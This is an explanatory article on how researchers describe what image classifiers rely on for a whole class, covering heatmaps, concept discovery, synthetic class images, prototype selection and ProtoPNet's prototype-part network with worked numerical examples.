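# How to find out what a class looks like to an image classifier: prototypes and concept discovery

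## What it means to describe a class as a network sees it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs, so no programmer writes down what makes a picture count as a zebra. A class-level explanation is an attempt to describe what a network relies on for a whole class. Some researchers produce one by building stored examples into the network, and others by searching a trained network for recurring patterns.

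In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) examined Inception-V3, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They found that players' jerseys were more important than the ball for the class "basketball". When they checked 50 of the training photographs, 48 contained a jersey. People wouldn't usually define basketball by its clothing, but a jersey is an excellent clue for a network trained only on photographs and labels, and nothing in the training discourages its use. The difficulty is finding out which clues a given network uses for a given label, and checking the answer.

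### From pixels to a score

A classifier can be split into an encoder, which turns an image into numbers called activations, and a head, which turns the activations into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers can make the split at any layer, though many make it just before the last.

The activations usually keep a rough map of the picture. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network whose encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with at least 128 numbers in each. A latent patch is the vector of numbers in one cell, which represents one region of the image. Each position in the vector is a channel, which tends to respond to some visual pattern. Vision transformers, a newer type of network that starts by cutting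 the image into small squares, end up with a similar grid.

The map is less exact than it looks, because by the last layer every cell contains information from elsewhere in the image. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measured this by applying the head to single cells of five networks trained on ImageNet. In the two that use transformer-style attention, Swin and MaxViT, at least one background cell gave the correct class in about 90% of photographs. When Karjauv masked the object, that fell to 36% and 38%, which suggests that much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object.

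Scoring single cells makes sense because of the arithmetic at the end of most modern classifiers. The network averages each channel over the whole grid (global average pooling). A linear last layer then multiplies each average *a* by a weight *w* for the class, and adds a constant *b*, the bias:

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

Because the head computes a weighted sum, scoring each latent patch separately and then averaging the scores gives the same logit as averaging the patches first and scoring the average.

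In an invented example, a toy network has four latent patches and three channels. The channels respond to a drooping muzzle, a brown-and-white coat and grass, though real channels seldom match single features so neatly. For the class "St Bernard", the head gives these channels weights of 3, 1 and 0, and has a bias of −1.

| Latent patch | Muzzle | Coat | Grass | Score of this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
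| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The top-left score is 3×4 + 1×2 + 0×0 − 1 = 13. The logit, computed from the averages in the bottom row, is 3×1 + 1×2 + 0×3 − 1 = 4, which is also the mean of the four patch scores.

### One picture or a whole class

The last column of the table is in effect a heatmap, an overlay that marks the regions of one image that most affect a score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) made heatmaps in almost this way in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They computed the weighted sum in each cell, leaving out the bias, and stretched the grid to the size of the photograph. Their map for "hen" picks out the bird's head, and the one for "barbell" picks out the plates. The map also depends on the class. On one photograph of a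 domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covers the flat part underneath.

A heatmap shows which region of an image matters, but not what about that region matters. In the toy example, the top-left patch stands out, but someone who saw only the map could not tell that the muzzle contributed 12 points and the coat 2. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a real case in which the network ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does little to explain the mistake. Their concept-based method traced it to two patterns that they interpret as dirt and ski pants, which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. They describe the difference between the two kinds of explanation as one between "where" and "what".

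People tend to guess at what a heatmap leaves out. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw identical heatmap-style explanations and confidently took them as evidence for opposite conclusions.

A class-level explanation has to identify what the network responds to in a class, and it has to hold across many photographs. A thousand heatmaps do not provide such an explanation on their own, because someone must still decide which highlighted regions show the same thing. Class-level explanations are often called "global", but the literature uses the word inconsistently. Ghorbani and colleagues apply it to explanations of either a class or a model, while *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reserves it for explanations of an entire model.

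### Typical and decisive

In the toy network, grass is the strongest channel on average but contributes nothing to the logit. This is possible because "grass goes with St Bernards" can mean three things. It can mean that many St Bernard photographs in the dataset include a lawn, which anyone could establish by counting, without a network. It can mean that the encoder's activations for these photographs regularly contain a grass pattern. Or it can mean that removing the grass pattern would change the score. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, use the same breed to make the point that a grass concept may help to describe the activations without being needed for the label.

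If the weight for grass changes from 0 to 1, the logit rises from 4 to 7, and grass contributes as much to it as the muzzle does. The photographs and activations stay the same, so nobody could detect this change from the activations alone.

How much a pattern matters for a class depends on how strongly it favours that class over the others, so a non-zero weight is not enough. If grass had a weight of 1 for every class, all the logits would rise by the same 3 points and the softmax probabilities would not change.

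Real networks show the same separation. Ghorbani and colleagues found that asphalt appears in almost every ImageNet picture of a police van but matters little to the prediction, while the lettering "Police" matters a lot. For basketball, the common accompaniment did matter. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested a pretrained network on ImageNet photographs from which the object had been painted out. The network still named some classes correctly from what remained, but mostly failed on others. In Karjauv's masking test, the background alone produced the right class in at least one cell in 25% to 38% of photographs across the five networks. This is weaker evidence, because a single cell in the grid was enough to count, and one cell rarely determines the final label.

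An artificial test gives more control because researchers can know in advance whether a network relies on a particular cue, which they almost never know with photographs from the web. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) trained one network to use a pink square as a cue and another to ignore it, then checked that its comparison method could tell the two apart.

Papers also differ on what makes a feature decisive. Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as important if the correct prediction requires it. *VisionLogic* (2025) instead selects, from the features active in an image, those that suffice to reproduce the prediction. For a ResNet, the median is one feature per image. The two tests can give different results when a photograph has two strong cues, because either cue may be enough on its own, so neither is required.

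A feature can affect a classifier's prediction without being part of the object. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear alongside it. For basketball, a jersey is spurious but still decides the classifier's prediction. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

### Where the photographs come from

What is typical of a class depends on who collected the pictures and how. Two collections recur throughout the research on class-level explanation.

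The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the images were collected. The organisers sent the name of each class to several image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that the object was in the picture. They encouraged the workers to accept cluttered scenes, but each image has only one label, whatever else is in it. A check of 1,500 test images found only 5 labelling errors, so careless labelling does not explain the jerseys. The surroundings are a more likely source, because in an average class the object fills about 36% of the frame and the network can use the rest. The classes also include 120 breeds of dog, so the network has to distinguish a St Bernard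 from many other dogs that people also photograph on lawns.

The other collection, CUB-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues took the photographs from Flickr and had online workers filter them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). The workers also drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the belly. All the species share the same basic parts, and even expert birdwatchers struggle to tell some pairs apart, including many sparrows. The collection therefore suits a method that compares one bird's head with another's, and researchers can check the regions it highlights against the marked parts.

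Two details affect how to read the bird results. Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to the box around the bird, which removes much of the background and presumably many potential shortcuts. Caltech, which hosts the collection, warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet. ProtoPNet's encoder starts from weights learned on ImageNet, so it may already have been trained on some of the test images.

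### Building the explanation in, or finding it afterwards

A prototype is a stored example that a network compares with new images. ProtoPNet uses prototypical parts, each covering a region such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It computes the logits from how closely the latent patches of a new photograph match these parts. Chen and colleagues stress that the comparison shown to the user is therefore part of how the network classifies the image.

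Concept discovery is post-hoc, meaning that it analyzes a trained network without changing it. The researcher collects activations for many images of one class and looks for recurring directions or clusters. Each of these is a concept, which the researcher illustrates with the image crops that express it most strongly. The researcher then scores how much each concept affects the class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues find these two steps, extraction and importance scoring, in all the main methods. The steps match the distinction between typical and decisive, since extraction finds what is typical of the activations and only the importance score measures the effect on the prediction.

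*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) still divides the field into models that use concepts to make predictions, such as ProtoPNet, and methods that analyse a model after training.

Both families have to produce results that people can understand and that are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computes. An explanation can easily meet the first demand without meeting the second. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a language system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Asking people whether an explanation looks convincing,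 or even whether it helps them, therefore cannot establish faithfulness.

Researchers disagree about how much an interpretable design guarantees. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), two of whom also worked on ProtoPNet, argue that explaining an opaque model after the fact can mislead people, and that interpretable networks can replace opaque ones without a general loss of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their objection applies even to ProtoPNet. Its similarity scores do enter the logit, but a person sees an image crop and has to guess which property of the crop the score measures.

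The gap is easier to measure with post-hoc concepts. They reproduce the activations only approximately, so one can feed the approximation through the head and see how far the logit moves. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the output is at most the error in the activations multiplied by a constant that measures how strongly the head can magnify a change. In the toy network, taking the three averages as the activations, that constant is √(3² + 1² + 0²), or about 3.2. But the bound does not show how much the channels differ. An error of 1 in the muzzle average shifts the logit by 3, while the same error in the grass average does not shift it at all. A set of concepts can therefore rebuild most of the activations and still lose the part that the head uses. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by adding a penalty to the concept search when the rebuilt activations change the predictions, and it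 reports more faithful concepts than earlier methods on three image collections.

Neither prototypes nor concept discovery is likely to give a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation simple enough to read must leave out some of what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

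## Before 2019: synthetic class images, selected examples and whole-image prototypes

Researchers looked for ways to picture a whole class well before ProtoPNet. Some generated an artificial image that a network scored highly for that class, and others selected real images to represent it. In a later design, researchers trained the network itself around a small set of prototypes, each representing an entire image.

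### Generating an image of a class

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) kept the weights of a trained ImageNet network fixed and adjusted the pixels of an image instead. They calculated how a small change in each pixel would alter the logit of a chosen class, changed all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised it, and repeated the process. This technique is known as activation maximisation. Their search looks for the image I with the highest value of

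S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit for class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts with every pixel at zero, which for this network meant the average training image, so the penalty discourages strong departures from that average.

They maximised the logit because the softmax probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. If two classes have logits of 4 and 3, lowering the second to 2 increases the first class's probability as much as raising the first to 5, but it adds nothing that belongs to the first class.

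The resulting images contain recognisable pieces of the object in arrangements that would not appear in a photograph. The penalty limits pixel intensity but does not require a plausible scene, and a vast number of implausible images also score highly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe images with several ostrich heads and no bodies. Each step of the search both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones. Repetition would also raise the score in the toy network from the previous section. If the muzzle pattern filled all four latent patches instead of one, its average would rise from 1 to 4 and the logit from 4 to 13.

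A single image also has to combine everything that raises the class score. Bell peppers may be red, yellow or green, whole or cut open, and the search can start forming a different kind of pepper in each corner of the image.

Nguyen and colleagues separated these varieties, which they call facets, by starting the search from a different image for each. They passed the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through a variant of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and recorded 4,096 activations per image near the end of the network. They reduced each image's activations to a point on a two-dimensional map and clustered the points into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started the search from that blurry average.

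The ten images for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background and green peppers on the plant. Those for "grocery store" include a shopfront and rows of produce. For two of the produce images, the network's top labels were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. The researchers chose the number ten, so it does not show how many facets the network distinguishes. Each search starts from averaged photographs, so some of what appears in the result may come from the photographs and not from the logit.

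### What became of synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic or real images better help people predict what activates a channel in an image classifier. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they studied channels inside Inception-V1, not class logits. Participants saw synthetic images or real photographs that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real photographs (chance was 50%), and they answered faster with the real photographs.

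Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a weakness in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the channel. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could work out what a channel did not respond to. Choosing by elimination inflates the scores, but it probably does not explain the advantage of real photographs. Borowski and colleagues found a similar gap, 73% for photographs against 65% for synthetic images, when participants saw only one strongly activating image and could not choose by elimination.

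The synthetic images in that experiment came from a method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, which works poorly on newer, deeper networks. One remedy is to search only among images that a separate generator network can produce. The results look realistic, but nobody can tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a lighter constraint, called MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. It relies on the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Olah's method adjusts both, and on a vision transformer it produced far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs contain. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over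 natural photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

image = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}), with φ chosen to maximise the logit

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. When Fel and colleagues made class images for a ResNet, six other classifiers assigned the intended class to 82–97% of the MACO images, compared with 20–64% of the images from Olah's method.

They also ran a study of class logits in which 174 people had to predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would score higher for a class. MACO images improved their predictions, while images from Olah's method gave no detectable improvement over showing nothing. The study did not test real photographs as an alternative, so it does not contradict Borowski's result.

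A more natural image is also not necessarily closer to what the network responds to most. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping and noise that MACO applies during the search, the logit more than doubled, but the images were further from real photographs of the class. They acknowledge that an image may need to look unnatural to reveal a shortcut.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a more basic doubt about whether synthetic images show how a network processes photographs. They altered networks so that the synthetic images showed whatever the researchers wanted, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary Inception-V1 by comparing the activations that synthetic images and photographs produce in each layer. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the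 activations for a synthetic cat image resembled those for photographs of cats about as little as those for photographs of other classes. Their similarity to the activations for cat photographs rose only in the last third.

They also proved a limit on what the highest- and lowest-scoring images can reveal. Two networks can have the same highest- and lowest-scoring images, with the same scores, yet score everything in between differently. Without strong further assumptions, nobody can guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a new image will score closer to the top or the bottom. This is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, since a method can help in many cases and still fail without warning. Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

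*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching to real photographs. It records how strongly each channel responds across photographs of a class, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repeated heads, because real photographs seldom contain them. In a user study and several other tests, the images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

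The change also affects how to interpret the image. In the toy network, grass has no weight, so maximising the St Bernard logit would give no reason to add it, but matching the activations of real photographs would add a lawn. The basic form of VITAL therefore shows what is typical of a class, not what determines the classifier's output. Görgün and colleagues also offer a version that weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, which should reduce this problem.

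Colin and colleagues now use synthetic images to supplement real ones. Their participants see one MACO image together with nine photographs and the corresponding heatmaps.

### Choosing real examples

Anyone who uses real images has to decide which ones to show. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) treat this as a covering problem. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype and count the images inside it as covered. A good set of prototypes covers many images of its own class and few of any other, and it contains few prototypes. They therefore minimise

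(uncovered images) + (wrong coverings) + λ × (number of prototypes)

where a wrong covering is an image that falls inside the ball of another class's prototype. They usually set λ to one divided by the number of images, so that the number of prototypes matters only as a tie-breaker.

Finding the best set takes too long on large collections, so their preferred algorithm adds one prototype at a time. A candidate's gain is the number of images of its class that it newly covers, minus the number of images from other classes in its ball, minus λ. The algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain and stops when no gain is positive.

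In an invented example, six photographs of St Bernards lie at positions 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10 on a line, and photographs of two other breeds lie at 8 and 10.5. The radius is 1.5, and λ is 1/8.

| Candidate | St Bernards covered | Other breeds covered | Gain at the start | Gain after choosing 2 | Gain after choosing 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.875 | chosen | chosen |
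| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.875 | 1.875 | chosen |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | −1.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The algorithm chooses the photographs at 2 and 6 and then stops. The St Bernard at 10 remains uncovered because a prototype there would also cover another breed.

Bien and Tibshirani saw the same behaviour on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Their prototypes for "7" include examples with and without a serif, but none that look much like a "1". The algorithm also chose many more prototypes for "0" than for "1", because people write "0" in more ways.

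A summary of this kind leaves out the unusual and ambiguous members of a class, which may be the ones a user most needs to see. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) therefore add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly, in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, measures the similarity of two images with a function k, called a kernel. It chooses prototypes z that make the following quantity small, where x stands for the images in the collection:

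MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets differ. The first term does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many images, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

To find criticisms, the algorithm calculates for each remaining image

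f(x) = average similarity to all images − average similarity to the prototypes

An image with averages of 0.3 and 0.1 has an f of 0.2, which suggests that the prototypes underrepresent similar images. As criticisms, MMD-critic selects images for which f is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for variety. For two dog breeds in ImageNet, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

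Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new photograph to one of six groups of similar animals, such as kinds of fox. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen photographs. Jitkrittum (2017) pointed out in journal-club slides that the study had only three or four participants, too few to establish the benefit of criticisms. In a later ImageNet comparison in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), however, MMD-critic scored lower with prototypes and criticisms together (50.6) than with prototypes alone (53.2).

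Neither selection method needs a classifier. Kim and colleagues compared the ImageNet photographs by their activations in a trained network, so their selection reflects which images have similar activations in that encoder. However, the calculation does not use the network's head, so the selected photographs can show what is typical of a class but not what determines the label.

### Learning prototypes and decoding them

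Prototypes affect the label if the network classifies images by comparing them with the prototypes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network of this kind in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Its encoder compresses an image into a vector, a prototype layer computes the squared distance from that vector to each of several learned prototype vectors, and a linear layer turns the distances into logits. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from its vector, so it can also draw the prototypes. Together, the encoder and decoder are called an autoencoder.

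Training minimises a sum of four terms, E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂:

- E is the classification error.
- R is the squared difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it.
- R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image.
- R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype.

Li and colleagues tested removing each of the last two terms on a collection of computer-rendered cars, which the network had to classify by viewing angle. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes became near-duplicates and the set no longer represented all the images. The complete network reached 93.5% accuracy on the cars, against 94.2% for a similar network without the interpretable parts. On handwritten digits, the accuracies were 99.22% and 99.23%, respectively.

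A decoded prototype can still mislead someone who looks only at the picture. The linear layer receives distances, so a negative weight means that the farther an image is from the prototype, the more that class's logit falls. One digit prototype looks like a "2", but its weight is −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". It therefore influences the logits for "7" and "8" more than the logit for "2".

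Li and colleagues did not test natural photographs, which are much harder for a decoder to reconstruct, and even the prototypes learned from simple images lost detail. The clothing prototypes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images, have fewer stripes and collars than the originals, and the car prototypes all have the same average colour. Li and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to discard details that do not matter for the label.

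The training terms suggest another possible explanation. R₂ pulls each prototype towards the middle of a group of images, and R pushes the decoder to average whatever the vector leaves unspecified. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while the squared error of a guess of 0 or 1 averages 0.5. The average of similar centred digits is still legible, but photographs of St Bernards differ in pose, lighting and background, so their average is a blur. A viewer cannot tell whether the missing detail was irrelevant to the classifier or too hard for the decoder to reproduce. ProtoPNet drops the decoder and shows parts of real training photographs instead.

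## 2019: ProtoPNet classifies by comparing image parts with stored examples

Chen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues' decoder did not produce realistic prototypes for the birds in CUB-200-2011. They therefore designed ProtoPNet so that training makes each prototype identical to a latent patch from a real photograph. Each prototype also represents part of an image instead of a whole one. A new photograph of a sparrow rarely resembles a stored one in pose, lighting and background all at once, but the bird's head may closely resemble a stored head.

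The group posted a draft in 2018 and presented the finished paper in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the seminal work on such networks and describes later designs by which components differ from ProtoPNet's.

### From latent patches to a logit

ProtoPNet starts with a standard encoder trained on ImageNet, such as a VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, and adds two small layers that set the number of channels. The second layer ends in a sigmoid, which maps every number to the range from 0 to 1 (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*). The output for one photograph is a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches.

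The next layer stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The layer measures the squared distance d² between every prototype and every latent patch by adding up the squared differences over all channels. That makes 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 comparisons for one photograph. It then converts each squared distance into a similarity score:

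similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant. According to *This Looks Like Those* (2023), ε prevents numerical overflow, since a perfect match would otherwise score infinity. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.10. Among close matches, dividing d² by 10 adds roughly 2.3 points, until d² is nearly as small as ε. The score therefore differs much more between good and excellent matches than between bad and terrible ones.

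For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This step, called max pooling, discards where the match was and how often it occurred. Repeating a pattern, such as adding a second identical head, therefore doesn't raise the logit in ProtoPNet, although it does in the toy network, which averages over the grid.

For each class, the head multiplies each of the 2,000 similarities by a weight and adds up the results, without a bias. Training pushes the weights between a prototype and other classes towards 0, while the weight for its own class usually ends up a little above 1. The logit for a species is therefore roughly the sum of the similarities to its ten prototypes.

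### A red-bellied woodpecker, worked through

Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The closest match is a prototype showing the head of another red-bellied woodpecker, with a similarity of 6.499. A wing prototype comes second with 4.392. The formula can be turned round to find out how close these matches are. Writing s for the similarity,

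d² = (1 − ε·eˢ) / (eˢ − 1)

With ε at 0.0001, the head gives (1 − 0.066) / 663, or about 0.0014, and the wing gives (1 − 0.008) / 79.8, or about 0.0124. Setting ε to zero would change the results only slightly, to 0.0015 and 0.0125. These are squared distances, so the distances are about 0.04 and 0.11. Each vector has at least 128 channels, with values from 0 to 1, so the typical difference per channel between the photographed head and the stored one is at most about 0.003. The wing's squared distance is nine times the head's, but its score is still two thirds of the head's.

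The table lists the three best-matching prototypes for the correct species and for the red-cockaded woodpecker, which Chen and colleagues show for comparison.

| Prototype | Similarity | d² | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 0.0014 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 0.0124 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third | 3.890 | 0.021 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, logit** | | | | **32.736** |
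| Red-cockaded, first | 2.452 | 0.094 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second | 2.125 | 0.136 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third | 1.945 | 0.167 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, logit** | | | | **16.886** |

The three red-bellied prototypes in the illustration contribute 16.9 of the 32.7 points, so almost half of the points come from prototypes that the illustration leaves out. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the omitted prototypes contribute well over half.

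A short list of prototypes may not fully explain a prediction. Suppose the three red-bellied scores are the highest of all 2,000. Someone who knew only these three could not rule out that every other prototype scored as high as 3.890. Ten prototypes of a rival species could then add up to about 39 points, far more than the 16.9 that the list accounts for. Soria and colleagues describe a procedure that adds the next-highest prototype to the list until no other class could overtake the predicted one, but the length of the final list cannot be known in advance.

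The same breakdown helps explain mistakes. In the 2018 draft, the network misclassified a Wilson's warbler as a prothonotary warbler, scoring 18.7 for prothonotary and 16.0 for Wilson's. An ordinary classifier would have given only these two logits, but the prototype scores also show that the bird's head matched a prothonotary prototype better than it matched two of the Wilson's warbler prototypes that also responded to the head.

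### Training, stage one: gathering patches around prototypes

The prototypes become useful only through training. They start as arbitrary vectors, and the encoder starts with features learned for another task. Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat.

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the head stays fixed. The 2018 draft describes a short warm-up that trains only the two added layers and the prototypes, so that large early errors do not damage the pretrained encoder. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, which the researchers expanded to about 1,200 by rotating, skewing, distorting and mirroring them. Training uses the species labels but not the marked body parts.

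Training minimises a sum of three terms:

CrossEntropy + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The other two terms are the cluster cost and the separation cost:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min_{j: pⱼ of class yᵢ} min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min_{j: pⱼ not of class yᵢ} min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Here n is the number of training photographs, yᵢ is the label of photograph i, z runs over that photograph's 49 latent patches, and pⱼ is the j-th prototype. For each photograph, the cluster cost uses the squared distance between the closest pair of a latent patch and a prototype of the correct species, and these distances are averaged over all photographs. The separation cost is computed the same way with the prototypes of all the wrong species, but has a minus sign, so training pushes those pairs apart.

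Suppose that the closest pair for one photograph has a squared distance of 0.3 among the prototypes of its own species and 0.5 among the others. Chen and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.8 and λ₂ to 0.08, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reused these values when it tested the network. With these weights, the two distances contribute 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the loss. Reducing the first squared distance by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.08, ten times the 0.008 gained by increasing the second by the same amount.

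Both costs depend only on the closest pair of patch and prototype. The cluster cost is low once one patch is close to one prototype of the right species, so it doesn't force the other nine prototypes to match anything in that photograph. It also doesn't require the ten to differ from one another.

Throughout this stage, every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. Chen and colleagues explain that the negative weight penalizes similarity to other classes' prototypes. If part of a sparrow image lies too close to a warbler prototype, the sparrow logit falls and the cross-entropy loss rises.

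The arithmetic makes the negative weight less important than it sounds. Let S_k be the sum of the similarities to the prototypes of class k, and S the sum over all classes. The logit for class k is then

S_k − 0.5·(S − S_k) = 1.5·S_k − 0.5·S

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. Weights of 1.5 and 0 would therefore give the same predictions and cross-entropy. Even with a weight of 0, a close match with a warbler prototype would lower the sparrow's probability, because it raises the warbler logit.

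### Stage two: projection

After the first stage, the prototypes lie near clusters of latent patches, but they are still free-floating vectors that correspond to no particular photograph. Projection replaces each one with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its own species:

pⱼ ← the patch z in Zⱼ with the smallest ‖z − pⱼ‖²

where Zⱼ contains all the latent patches of that species. With about 30 photographs of 49 patches each, a prototype has roughly 1,500 candidates. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *ProtoPNet*, the code package that accompanies the paper, use the original photographs for this step and not the distorted copies, so every prototype has a genuine photograph behind it.

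The restriction to the same species is necessary because each prototype provides evidence for one class. Without it, a prototype for the common tern might turn into a patch of a black tern.

Two prototypes can end up as the same patch. In the 2018 draft, two of the three best matches for a common tern were identical, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues treat such a pair as one prototype with a weight of 2.646. The calculation is still correct, but the species then has fewer than ten distinct parts, so ten is best read as an upper limit.

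### When projection leaves the prediction unchanged

Projection could damage the classifier, since it moves 2,000 vectors at once without checking the effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for a photograph that the network classified correctly beforehand. Let r be the distance between a prototype and its nearest latent patch in that photograph before projection, and let δ be some number between 0 and 1. The theorem needs four assumptions:

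- For every prototype, the patch that was nearest before projection is still the nearest afterwards.
- The prototypes do not move far. A prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1+δ) − 1)·r, and its r is at most √(1−δ). A prototype of any other class moves by at most θ·r − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

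Under these assumptions, the logit of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m·log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the two highest logits were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction therefore stays the same.

The two factors inside the logarithm come from the similarity formula. For the correct class, the permitted move can increase the squared distance to the patch by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so the denominator d² + ε grows by at most that factor. The numerator d² + 1 is at most 2 − δ before the move, because r² is at most 1 − δ, and it can never drop below 1, so it shrinks by a factor of at most 2 − δ. Each similarity can therefore fall by at most log((1+δ)(2−δ)), and the sum of all m similarities by at most m times that amount.

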